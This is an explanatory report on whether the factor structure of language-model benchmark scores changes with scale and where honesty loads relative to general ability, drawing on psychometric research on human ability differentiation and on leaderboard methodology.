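# Does the factor structure of language-model abilities change with scale, and where does honesty load?

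## What a factor, a loading and a general ability are

Factor analysis is a statistical method for explaining why scores on many different tests rise and fall together. The psychologist Charles Spearman developed it in the early twentieth century to study human intelligence, and researchers now also apply it to large language models, the AI systems that read and write text. Developers grade these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as a few thousand mathematics problems, with a rule for marking the answers. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, and factor analysis summarizes this pattern as one general ability plus some narrower ones.

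It is unclear whether this picture holds for models of every size. The correlations among benchmarks might weaken or change pattern as models gain parameters (the adjustable numbers inside them) or training computation. Some psychologists hold that ability tests correlate less strongly among more able people, a hypothesis called ability differentiation, and the same might be true of large models.

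Another question is whether a model's honesty rises with its general ability or varies separately. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found it hard to predict in advance which safety benchmarks would correlate with capability. The answer therefore has to be computed, and explaining the computation requires a few terms.

### Scores that rise and fall together

The analysis starts with a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Analysts normally standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives every benchmark a mean of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1. A standardised score of +1 then means one standard deviation above the average of the models in the table. The same model would get a different standardised score if the table contained different models, so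 every number calculated from these scores describes a population of models rather than a single model.

The correlation between two benchmarks is the average, over models, of the product of each model's standardised scores on the two. It runs from −1 to 1. If the correlation between a mathematics and a coding benchmark is 0.7, a straight-line fit predicts that a model one standard deviation above average in mathematics will be 0.7 standard deviations above average in coding.

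Psychologists call it a positive manifold when every pair of ability tests correlates positively. Spearman (1904) reported one for schoolchildren in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. Classics and French correlated at 0.83, and the weakest pair, music and pitch discrimination, correlated at 0.40.

### The one-factor equation

Spearman's explanation was that a single unobserved variable feeds into every test. In symbols, for test $j$:

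$$x_j = \lambda_j \, g + e_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the score, $g$ is the general factor, $\lambda_j$ is the test's loading and $e_j$ is the remainder. The factor has one standardised value for each model. The loading is specific to the test and measures how strongly the test depends on the factor. The remainder is whatever is peculiar to that test, plus measurement error.

Standardising the variables is only bookkeeping, as Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, points out. The substance lies in the assumptions that the remainders correlate neither with the factor nor with one another. If that is right, the factor is the only reason any two tests correlate. Multiply the equations for two tests together, average over models, and every term containing a remainder drops out:

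$$r_{jk} = \lambda_j \lambda_k$$

So the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. By the same algebra, a loading is the correlation between a test and the factor.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reasoning benchmark correlates 0.72 with a mathematics benchmark and 0.63 with a coding benchmark, while mathematics and coding correlate 0.56. Multiplying the two reasoning correlations and dividing by the third cancels the mathematics and coding loadings, leaving the square of the reasoning loading. That square is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. The same steps give 0.8 for mathematics and 0.7 for coding.

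A squared loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor accounts for. The three shares are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49, which average 0.647, so the factor explains about 65% of the variance in the set. On human intelligence tests, the general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*.

Suppose we also give the same models an honesty test, scored so that higher means more honest, and the scores correlate −0.45, −0.40 and −0.35 with the three benchmarks. Dividing each correlation by that benchmark's loading gives −0.5 every time (−0.45/0.9, −0.40/0.8 and −0.35/0.7), so honesty loads −0.5 on general ability. The more capable models in this table tend to be less honest, but general ability accounts for only a quarter of the variance in honesty.

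| Score | Correlation with reasoning | With mathematics | With coding | Loading | Loading squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | – | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics | 0.72 | – | 0.56 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Coding | 0.63 | 0.56 | – | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Honesty | −0.45 | −0.40 | −0.35 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Refusing to help with break-ins | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | about 0.05 | below 0.01 |

The agreement among the three divisions is a check on the equation. Three tests give three correlations and three unknown loadings, which leaves no correlation to check the equation against. With a fourth test, there are six correlations and only four loadings, so the equation can fail. If honesty had correlated −0.10 with mathematics instead of −0.40, the divisions would have given −0.5, −0.125 and −0.5. No single loading for honesty would fit all three, and the analyst would have to conclude that honesty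 and mathematics share something besides general ability. Spearman's own check, the tetrad equation, is the same comparison in another form: for any four tests, $r_{12}r_{34} = r_{13}r_{24}$.

The score in the last row of the table has a loading near zero on general ability. A loading near zero can mean that the test measures a separate trait or that the test is broken, since random numbers would also load near zero. The first would be good news, because it would mean that a safety property varies independently of capability, but the loading alone isn't enough to establish it.

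High variance explained does not show that the one-factor equation is correct. Shalizi cites simulations by Peterson (2000) in which a few factors easily "explained" 40 or 50% of the variance in data that no factor model had produced.

### Factors and principal components

Many analysts compute the first principal component instead of fitting the equation above. This component is the weighted sum of the standardised scores that has the largest possible variance when the squares of the weights add up to 1. In the three-benchmark example, the weights are about 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55. The sum has a variance of 2.28, which is 76% of the benchmarks' total variance of 3, compared with the 65% that the factor explained.

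The extra eleven points come from how the two methods treat the diagonal of the correlation matrix, which holds each test's correlation with itself. Principal component analysis leaves these values at 1, so it analyses all of a test's variance, including noise. Factor analysis replaces each 1 with an estimate of the proportion of variance that the test shares with the others (0.81, 0.64 and 0.49 here). *An Overview of Statistical Data Analysis* (2019) notes that the two methods usually give similar patterns of loadings but quite different amounts of variance explained. In the example, the component correlates 0.90, 0.88 and 0.83 with the benchmarks, which puts them in the right order but makes the weakest test look better than it should.

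*Sequential Confirmatory Factor Analysis* (2025) makes the related criticism that noisy items can get too much weight in a component. Even three uncorrelated benchmarks would yield a first component that explains at least a third of the variance, because there are only three of them. A variance figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it and how many tests were used.

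For ranking models, the first component is often good enough. A model's capability score is its position on the general factor or the first component, and analysts should compute it from capability benchmarks alone. If the honesty test were included, part of any correlation between honesty and the score would be honesty's correlation with itself. In the example, with the honesty test left out, honesty correlates −0.46 with the component score. This is slightly weaker than its true loading of −0.5 because the component includes some of each benchmark's noise.

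Shalizi points out that data can contradict a factor model, which is a hypothesis about what produced the scores, but not a principal component, which is only a calculation from them.

### A cause or only a summary

Even if the one-factor equation passes every check, general ability may not be a single thing that makes models good at reasoning, mathematics and coding. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) uses two analogies to distinguish two interpretations of a factor. If you take many readings from a set of mediocre thermometers, the factor behind them is temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index also summarises many numbers, but it doesn't make companies prosper. Psychologists call the first kind of factor reflective and the second formative.

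Spearman took the thermometer view, in which one general ability causes test scores to correlate. Godfrey Thomson answered him in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916). On Thomson's account, the mind holds a very large number of small independent abilities, and each test draws on a random subset of them. Two tests correlate because their subsets overlap. This account can reproduce the correlations in the worked example. Suppose there are 1,000 independent abilities, and reasoning draws on 810 of them, mathematics on 640 and coding on 490. Reasoning and mathematics will share about 518 abilities by chance. If each score is the sum of its abilities, their correlation is 518 divided by the square root of 810 × 640, which is 0.72. The correlations for the other two pairs are 0.63 and 0.56. Factor analysis recovered a single general factor from these same correlations, even though Thomson's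 model contains no such factor.

Thomson checked the idea with a deck of cards and 5,220 rolls of dice. Shalizi reran it in software with 50 test-takers, 11 tests and 500 independent abilities. One factor "explained" 42% of the variance, and the standard test of fit did not reject the one-factor model (p = 0.24). Over 200 repetitions, the test did little better than chance at detecting that the model was false. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests, as an idea for someone to try, that the geometric shape of the data might distinguish the two accounts where correlations cannot.

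van der Maas and colleagues offer another way to get a positive manifold without a general cause, which they call mutualism. Abilities start out independent and then help one another grow, as vocabulary helps reasoning and reasoning helps a child infer what new words mean. They borrow the mathematics from ecology:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\, x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

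Ability $x_i$ grows at rate $a_i$ towards its own ceiling $K_i$, and each other ability $x_j$ boosts it with strength $M_{ij}$. The ceilings are uncorrelated across abilities, so there is no common source of talent at the start, but the abilities still become correlated. When all the boosts are equal, the equation implies exactly the same covariance pattern as a one-factor model with equal loadings.

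After a century of work, researchers have not settled on any of the three accounts or agreed on what Spearman's factor physically is. Critics of Thomson object that brain damage sometimes knocks out one specific skill, whereas a shared pool of abilities would suggest general impairment. Critics of mutualism say the general factor is already stable at age three, before abilities could have helped each other much, though proponents dispute this argument. Correlations from a single occasion cannot settle the matter, so studies that follow people over time are more informative. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* tracked 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People with higher vocabulary scores gained more in reasoning, and those with higher reasoning scores gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism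 model described the changes better than a general-factor model did.

A general factor in language-model scores may simply reflect a difference between two groups of models. Shalizi reports a theorem that a one-factor model has the same means and covariances as some mixture of two clusters. For example, a score matrix might contain twenty old, small models and twenty new, large ones. Suppose the benchmarks are uncorrelated within each group, but the new models score higher on all of them. When the groups are pooled, every correlation becomes positive, and the single factor that explains these correlations mostly reflects whether a model is new and large.

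It seems safest to treat general ability in language models as a summary of their test scores, not a cause of them, until someone shows otherwise. A loading of −0.5 for honesty then means that the more capable models in the collection tended to score lower on honesty. It does not show that making a particular model more capable would make it less honest.

### Accuracy, truthfulness, honesty and propensity

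This report has so far used "honesty" loosely, and much of the confusion in this field comes from doing so. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) separates three relations among what an AI system believes, what it says, and the facts.

- Accuracy is agreement between belief and fact. A model that believes Canberra is the capital of Australia is accurate on that point. (Evans and colleagues use the word "undeluded".)
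- Truthfulness is agreement between statement and fact. A model that says the capital is Canberra is truthful, whatever it believes.
- Honesty is agreement between statement and belief. A model that believes the capital is Sydney, and says so, is honest and wrong.

| The model believes | The model says | Accurate | Truthful | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | yes | yes | yes |
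| Canberra | Sydney | yes | no | no |
| Sydney | Sydney | no | no | yes |
| Sydney | Canberra | no | yes | no |

The last row looks contrived, but it describes a model that tries to mislead and tells the truth by accident.

All this assumes that a model has beliefs and that someone can find out what they are. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, count a model's answer as a belief if the model gives it when nothing pushes it to deceive and its answers to related questions agree. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no access to a model's beliefs. Partly because of this difficulty, Evans and colleagues wanted regulators to demand truthfulness instead. They also worried that a system under pressure to be honest but rewarded for a falsehood might come to believe it. *Honesty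 and Its Limits* (2026) replies that this problem comes from an overly simple definition of honesty. That may be so, but the simple definition can be scored, and an entry in a score matrix has to be a number. A further point in favour of honesty is the observation in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that even an agent with limited knowledge can always be honest, whereas nobody can be truthful about everything.

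Honesty also differs in kind from skill at mathematics because it is a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a propensity as what a system tends to do, rather than what it can do. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing phishing email, but how often it writes one when asked is a propensity.

More capability is better, but more of a propensity, such as caution, often isn't. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice among $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15, but a reckless model takes the $500 gamble and an overcautious one takes the $10. Factor analysis can miss this pattern because a loading measures a straight-line relation. If models go from reckless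 to sensible to overcautious as they become more capable, their scores on such a test rise and then fall, and the loading can be near zero even though caution rises with capability.

### What rides on the answer

Truthfulness mixes accuracy with honesty, so one model can score higher than another without lying less. Take questions with two possible answers, and two models that each state their belief on 70% of the questions and the opposite on the rest. The small model's beliefs are right on 60% of the questions, the large model's on 90%. Assume that each model is as likely to lie when its belief is right as when it is wrong. The small model then says something true 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.7 from honest answers, plus 0.4 × 0.3 from lies that happen to be true). The large model does so 66% of the time, twelve points more, although both lie on 30% of the questions.

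A developer could put those twelve points in a press release as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues call presenting capability gains as safety gains "safetywashing". A large positive loading on general ability is the warning sign, because a score with that loading will probably keep rising as models grow, whether or not anyone works on their conduct.

A negative loading distorts the comparison in the opposite direction. If honesty has a loading of −0.5, the straight-line trend predicts that a model one standard deviation more capable than its predecessor will score half a standard deviation lower on honesty. A developer who kept honesty constant between the two models would have done better than the trend predicts, but comparing their honesty scores would show no progress.

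## What research on human ability differentiation found

A loading describes all the test-takers together, so it can hide a difference between weaker and stronger ones. Spearman suspected such a difference in people. Tucker-Drob recounts in *Differentiation of Cognitive Abilities Across the Life Span* (2009) that in 1927 Spearman compared the average correlation among 12 ability tests in two groups of children. It was 0.466 in 78 normal children and 0.782 in 22 children he labelled "defective". He took this to mean that general ability matters less to test scores in people who have more of it.

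Spearman was tentative about the idea. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman’s law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, quote his remark that "possibly there exists further a genuine law of diminishing returns" in mental life. Later psychologists dropped the "possibly" and called the idea Spearman's law of diminishing returns, or ability differentiation. But twenty-two children is a small group, and the spread of ability can also differ between two groups. Correlations fall when an analyst looks only at a narrow band of test-takers, a problem called range restriction. Much of the later research was designed to avoid this problem.

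### Why abler people's scores might correlate less

Spearman explained ability differentiation by comparing general ability to fuel and each specific skill to a steam engine, where doubling the coal does not double the speed.

A more literal version of this idea is the central deficit. The psychologist Douglas Detterman, who revived the subject in 1989 with his colleague Daniel, treats the mind as a system of connected parts. If an important part works badly, it limits every part that depends on it, and the person does about equally badly at everything. Someone without the deficit can be good at one thing and mediocre at another. In Mike Anderson's similar theory of intelligence, a basic processing mechanism limits several specialised processors, and the slower the mechanism runs, the more it determines their output.

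*Intelligence and the Differentiation Hypothesis* (Deary, Egan and colleagues, 1996) also describes an economic analogy for differentiation. Poor households all spend their money on housing, food and clothing, while rich ones can spend it on almost anything. Abler people may likewise put their ability into whatever interests them. Tucker-Drob similarly suggests that complex skills combine simpler ones, so people who have mastered the simple ones have more ways to specialise.

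These accounts seem to disagree about where in the ability range the effect should appear. If a deficit causes it, correlations should be high at the bottom and level off once nobody has the deficit, but if diverging interests cause it, correlations should keep falling at the top. Deary and colleagues report average correlations among subtests by IQ band for three large samples. Two come from Detterman and Daniel's analysis of the Wechsler intelligence tests, and the third is of Scottish children.

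| IQ band | Wechsler adult sample | Wechsler children's sample | Scottish children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 78 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 78–92 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 93–107 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 108–122 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Above 122 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The correlations fall steeply at first and then level off, which fits a deficit better than diverging interests. The open-ended bands at the top and bottom probably cover a wider range of ability than the 15-point bands between them, and this alone would raise their correlations. But it would raise them at both ends, and the correlations are still much higher in the bottom band than in the top one.

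Tucker-Drob gives different figures for Detterman and Daniel's study, with average correlations falling from about 0.7 to about 0.4. The figures probably differ because Detterman and Daniel also corrected their correlations for the narrow range within each band. Deary and colleagues distrust such corrections because the corrections assume that the relation between two tests is the same at every level of ability, which contradicts the hypothesis.

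### The Irish schoolchildren

Deary and colleagues avoided the correction by choosing groups with equal spread. Their sample was 10,535 Irish schoolchildren, mostly aged 14 to 17, who had taken the eight Differential Aptitude Tests. They used one test, such as verbal reasoning, to select a low group with an average IQ of around 90 and a high group of around 110, separately for younger and older children. A custom program matched the groups so that each had about half the spread of the full sample. They then computed the first principal component of the other seven tests, and repeated the procedure with each of the eight tests as the selector.

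Splitting the children by total score, though simpler, would have artificially lowered the correlations between tests, because among children with the same total, a higher score on one test must be offset by lower scores on others.

The verbal reasoning split used 1,471 of the children. The first component explained 43.6% of the variance in the low scorers and 36.2% in the high scorers. Seven uncorrelated tests would already give about 14%, so it helps to convert these shares into average correlations. If the component explains a share $V$ of the variance in $p$ tests, the average correlation is roughly

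$$\bar r = \frac{pV - 1}{p - 1}$$

With seven tests, 43.6% corresponds to an average correlation of (3.05 − 1)/6 = 0.34, and 36.2% to 0.26. The other splits gave less consistent results. The table averages the younger and older groups.

| Test used for the split | Low scorers (%) | High scorers (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal reasoning | 43.6 | 36.2 | 7.4 |
| Space relations | 52.9 | 46.3 | 6.6 |
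| Numerical ability | 46.2 | 40.9 | 5.3 |
| Language usage | 47.1 | 45.2 | 1.9 |
| Clerical speed and accuracy | 61.0 | 60.3 | 0.7 |
| Mechanical reasoning | 52.0 | 51.9 | 0.1 |
| Spelling | 51.7 | 52.0 | −0.3 |
| Abstract reasoning | 44.5 | 49.9 | −5.4 |

The average gap is only about two points, so quoting the verbal split alone, the largest of eight results, overstates it. Deary and colleagues argue for leaving out the abstract reasoning split because only 303 children scored high on it, against 1,164 who scored low. Leaving it out would raise the average gap to about three points. However, a similar problem affects a result that favours the hypothesis. In the numerical split, the gap was 6.9 points among younger children, whose low group had only 70 members, and 3.7 points among older children, who had about a thousand in each group.

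The study ruled out the explanation that the tests measured able children less reliably, which alone would make their scores correlate less. Deary and colleagues compared odd-numbered with even-numbered questions and found that five of the eight tests were slightly more reliable for high scorers. Only the numerical ability test was slightly less reliable for them.

### How well the finding has held up

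Some later studies found much bigger gaps. Tucker-Drob reports that Kane, Oakland and Brand (2006) applied the Irish method to 6,359 Americans and found that one factor explained 52% of the variance in the low group and 29% in the high group. His own study covered 6,273 people aged 4 to 101 who had taken tests of seven broad abilities. He let the line relating each ability to the general factor bend, instead of splitting people into groups. The line flattened towards the top for all seven abilities in schoolchildren, students and other adults, but the bend was statistically significant in only 11 of the 21 cases. Between the 7th and the 93rd percentile of general ability, the share of variance that the factor explained fell by roughly 20 to 45 points. Those percentiles are more than twice as far apart as the Irish groups, but that difference is far too small to explain a gap at least ten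 times as large.

Results are more consistent in direction when many studies are considered together. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis*, combined 408 studies from 106 articles published over a century. Average correlations and loadings on the general factor both fell as the ability of the sample rose, and this effect stayed nearly constant over the period. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022), a systematic review limited to methodologically sound studies, covered 51 studies and 264,300 people. Most of the results supported ability differentiation in both children and adults, with effects large enough to matter in practice.

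Arden and Plomin reported "scant evidence" of differentiation in the title of their study of British twins, who took four tests at each of ages 7, 9 and 10. They split the children on the test that loaded most strongly on general ability and analysed the other three. They also divided the data into halves, with one twin from each pair in each half, which gave six comparisons across the three ages. The low group had the larger first component in all six, but the gap was statistically significant only at age 7. The average gap was about three points, equivalent to a difference of about 0.04 in the average correlation. The Irish average is equivalent to about 0.02, so the two studies differ more in how they describe their results than in the results themselves.

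Other null results are harder to explain away. Arden and Plomin cite evidence against the hypothesis from a study of two samples of Danish conscripts, each with more than 25,000 men. Wechsler standardisation samples, the representative groups a test publisher uses to set its norms, showed no ability differentiation in the United States, Canada, Australia or the Netherlands. *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025), an analysis of 4,129 people led by the psychologist Moritz Breit, did find differentiation at every age in German Wechsler samples. In *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance*, Sorjonen, Madison and Melin (2021) suggest that the effect may generally be a statistical artefact.

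On balance, ability differentiation in people is probably real, but its size is much less certain and depends heavily on the tests, the range of ability and the method.

Differentiation may also extend beyond ability tests. In *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?*, Hajovsky, Niileksela and colleagues (2023) divided American schoolchildren into the bottom quarter, the middle half and the top quarter by general ability. General ability had a stronger relative effect on reading in the bottom quarter, while narrower abilities mattered relatively more in the other two groups. These differences appeared in only some comparisons.

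### Ability differentiation is not age differentiation

*Binet's Error* distinguishes two hypotheses that are easy to confuse because children become more able as they get older. Ability differentiation concerns differences between more and less able people of the same age. Age differentiation is the idea that abilities become less closely related as a child develops. Henry Garrett, who proposed age differentiation, wrote in 1946 of "an amorphous general ability" breaking down into distinct aptitudes.

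Two theories of development make opposite predictions about how correlations between abilities change with age. In Raymond Cattell's investment theory, children start with a general ability and invest it in particular subjects, depending on their schooling and interests, so their abilities should become less correlated. In mutualism, growth in one ability promotes growth in others, so correlations should rise.

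Age differentiation mostly does not appear in children, although it should if ability differentiation is real and children gain ability with age. Tucker-Drob included age and ability in the same model and found that some general loadings rose during childhood and fell during adulthood, the reverse of the usual prediction. He suggests that the demands on children rise along with their abilities, but calls this explanation purely speculative. Blum and Holling also found that correlations rise with age, and the 2022 review found no support for age differentiation in children and adolescents. In the Irish data, Deary and colleagues found an age effect only in the spelling split, where the first component explained more of the variance in the older children, again the reverse of the prediction. However, their younger and older groups were less than three years apart.

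According to *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower* (Petrova, 2026), Breit's team found that the general factor weakens until early primary school, strengthens from about age eight into early adulthood, and weakens again from the thirties to about sixty. A study that compared only two ages could therefore find a stronger factor, a weaker one, or little change, depending on which ages it compared.

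In *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025) argue that researchers had been looking for the wrong evidence for investment. If children invest in particular subjects, variation specific to those subjects should grow, whether or not the general loadings shrink. They analysed data from 17,979 American children tested up to seven times between kindergarten and fifth grade in mathematics, reading, science, working memory and cognitive flexibility. Each score loaded on both a general factor and a factor specific to its domain.

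The general loadings showed no consistent trend. In mathematics, the general loading went from 0.88 at the start of kindergarten to 0.84 in fifth grade. The mathematics-specific loading rose from −0.03 to 0.41 in fourth grade, then fell to 0.38. The share of variance explained by the specific factor rose from almost zero to about 17% at its peak. Reading and working memory changed similarly, while science changed little. The same data supported ability differentiation. Of 34 estimates of how the general factor's effect changes with its level, 26 showed the effect weakening at higher levels, two showed it strengthening, and six did not differ significantly from zero.

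The increase in specific loadings may be partly due to the tests. In second grade, a computer version of the card-sorting task replaced the physical cards, and the task's specific loading rose from 0.11 to 0.39 that year. The model also used a single mathematics factor for all seven occasions, so a low loading in kindergarten might only mean that counting at age five has little to do with fractions at age ten, once general ability is accounted for.

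### What each hypothesis predicts for language models

All of these studies are about people. To apply their hypotheses to language models, an analyst has to decide what in a person corresponds to scale (parameter count or training compute).

Model scale could correspond to ability. Small models may have central deficits of their own. For example, a model that loses track of a long question will lose marks in mathematics, coding and reasoning. If only some small models have this defect, their scores in all three will rise and fall together. Once every model is large enough to avoid it, the remaining differences will come from narrower skills, and the correlations between scores will drop.

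Scale could instead correspond to age and learning, since more training gives a model more material to learn from. The analyst then has to choose between the two developmental theories before looking at the data, because otherwise any change would count as support for a theory. Under investment, extra training would go in different directions in different models, such as code in one and foreign languages in another. Under mutualism, learning to code would also make a model better at reasoning, and vice versa.

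Scale may also correspond to neither. Developers design their models and train them to do well on known tests, often with the aim of matching or beating competitors' scores. If the developers with the largest budgets all work on the same benchmarks, scores on those benchmarks could become more correlated among large models, or less correlated if the developers specialise. Either change would come from commercial decisions, and different decisions would reverse it.

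| Scale corresponds to | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | General loadings fall on most benchmarks as capability rises, in groups with equal spread. Small but capable models follow the pattern of the large ones. | Loadings stay level or rise, or they fall with parameter count even among equally capable models. |
| Learning, through investment | Domain-specific loadings grow with training compute, while general loadings stay level or fall. | Domain-specific loadings do not grow. |
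| Learning, through mutualism | Correlations among different domains rise as training proceeds, across many separately trained models. | Those correlations stay level or fall. |
| Neither | The factor structure follows the developer, the release date or the choice of target benchmarks. Change with scale disappears among models built to one recipe and on tests that developers have not seen. | The change persists among such models and on such tests. |

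The first two readings are hard to tell apart if the largest models are also the most capable and the most heavily trained. Tucker-Drob could separate ability from age because his sample included people of higher and lower ability at every age. A similar analysis of models would need a sample in which some small models outperform larger ones and some heavily trained models score no better than lightly trained ones.

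An effect as large as those found in humans would also be hard to detect in language models. In the earlier three-benchmark example, the average correlation was 0.64. The Irish verbal split reduced the average correlation by about a quarter, and the same reduction here would lower it to 0.48. The average reduction across all eight Irish splits would lower it only to 0.60. With 40 models in each group, the standard error of a single correlation near 0.6 is about 0.1. Bardach and colleagues cite a power analysis that put the minimum sample for detecting ability differentiation with their method at 1,450 people.

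## Choosing models and benchmarks and extracting a general factor

Many of the language models on public leaderboards are closely related, so even leaderboards with thousands of entries may have too few independent models for an analysis that needs more than a thousand test-takers. The largest of these, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, held 4,576 models when it closed in March 2025. They included fine-tunes (existing models trained a little further), merges (blends of several models' parameters) and quantised copies (the same parameters stored less precisely).

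### Which models count as separate test-takers

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed 4,287 models from this leaderboard and call the problem pseudo-replication. Counting relatives as new test-takers makes every correlation look more precise than it is. Suppose $n$ models come in families of $k$, and shares $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ of the variance on two benchmarks lie between families rather than within them. As a rough guide, the correlation between the benchmarks is then only as precise as one from this many independent models:

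$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho_1\rho_2}$$

If 400 models consist of 20 fine-tunes of each of 20 base models, and both shares are 0.8, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.64 = 13.2. The 400 models then give about as much information as 30 independent models, and the standard error of a correlation near zero is 0.18 instead of 0.05. Unequal family sizes are a further problem, because if 300 of the 400 models descend from one base model, the correlations mostly reflect what fine-tuning does to that model.

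Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face and ended with 591. They first used a clustering program to remove near-duplicates, which left 2,680. They then dropped 264 models that had since vanished from the site and one that appeared twice. Finally, they treated two models as too similar to count separately if they had the same number of parameters and their names were within 20 single-character edits of each other. Results were much the same with 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, which is reassuring, but comparing names misses fine-tunes of the same base model that have unrelated names. The median model in the final sample had 7.24 billion parameters, the same as Mistral 7B, a popular base model, so many of the 591 are probably derived from it.

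Leaderboard scores also vary with who submitted the model. Hardy and colleagues attributed about 9% of the variation in scores to the contributor, 4% to the model's architecture and 2% to its type (chat model, merge and so on). The largest share, 43%, came from differences in difficulty between benchmarks. Standardising each benchmark's scores removes those differences, so contributors account for roughly 15% of the variation left for a factor analysis to explain. "Contributor" here covers everything associated with a submitter, such as training data, recipes and record-keeping, so the figure does not isolate the effect of any one practice.

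The simplest remedy is to keep only one model derived from each base model. If that leaves too few models, an analyst can keep them all and estimate uncertainty by resampling whole families instead of single models.

Newer leaderboards contain another kind of duplicate, because developers now offer one model with several settings for how long it reasons before answering. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which gives each setting its own row. The main analysis kept those rows separate. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, instead merged the settings and kept each model's best score on each benchmark.

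### Base models or instruction-tuned ones

A base model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by instruction tuning, which is further training on following requests. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models, some base and some instruction-tuned. Instruction tuning correlated 0.44 with their reasoning factor and −0.50 with their language-modelling factor, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word. So when a sample includes both kinds of model, tuning alone can make two sets of tests load on separate factors.

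Hardy and colleagues found a similar split after controlling for general ability. Models with instruction formatting did much better on the part of performance specific to IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, but worse on the part specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories. The gain was stable across repeated analyses (a reliability of 0.99), but the loss was much less stable (0.47).

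Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided the issue by using only base models in their main analysis. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, used only instruction-tuned models. Studies of honesty will mostly need to do the same, because a base model may continue a text in any speaker's voice, which makes it unclear whose statements to compare with whose beliefs. The capability scores should come from the same tuned versions.

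### Which benchmarks to include

A capability score used to judge honesty has to leave out honesty tests, but several published general factors include them. Ruan and colleagues included TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. So did Burnell and colleagues and Maimon and colleagues, who also included BBQ, a test of social bias. One of Zhu's twelve benchmarks, AA-Omniscience, is a knowledge test that deducts marks for hallucinated answers. None of these choices was wrong for its own purpose, but an analyst studying honesty should recompute the factor without the honesty tests.

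Overlap among tests inflates the general factor. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Their composites for ethics, health and miscellaneous knowledge correlated at 0.98 to 0.99, so they were practically one test entered three times. None of the twelve tests measured spatial ability, and Ilić and Gignac accept that this narrowness may have strengthened their factor.

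Results can look quite different with a wider range of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapted three tests from clinical psychology for language models. The combined score correlated 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, but the picture version of one test, a visual pattern puzzle, correlated only 0.09 with that average. Both correlations come from at most ten models, so either could be far off.

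Test scores can also correlate for reasons unrelated to ability. If some models often ignore the required answer format, they lose marks on every strictly marked test, and those tests then correlate more than general ability can explain. Psychologists call this leftover correlation local dependence. Hardy and colleagues found it among individual questions under every factor structure they tried. They also shuffled the questions among the benchmarks and refitted the factor models. The more flexible structures still fit well, so a good fit does not prove that each benchmark measures a distinct skill.

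### Missing scores

No leaderboard tests every model on every benchmark, so Zhu set a rule for inclusion before looking at any scores. A benchmark needed scores from at least 60 models, and a model needed scores on at least eight of the thirteen benchmarks that qualified. This reduced 548 rows to 421. Only 96 of these had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the main analysis, and Zhu used those 96 for every statistical test. Requiring the thirteenth benchmark, the image-based MMMU-Pro, would have left at most 66.

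Dropping incomplete rows is safe when the gaps are unrelated to ability. Before discarding 181 of the Open LLM Leaderboard's 4,576 models, Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found no link between missing results and a model's size, date or overall performance. In Zhu's data, however, the newest benchmarks have scores mainly for recent, leading models. The 96 complete rows are therefore a narrower group than the 421, which could cause range restriction.

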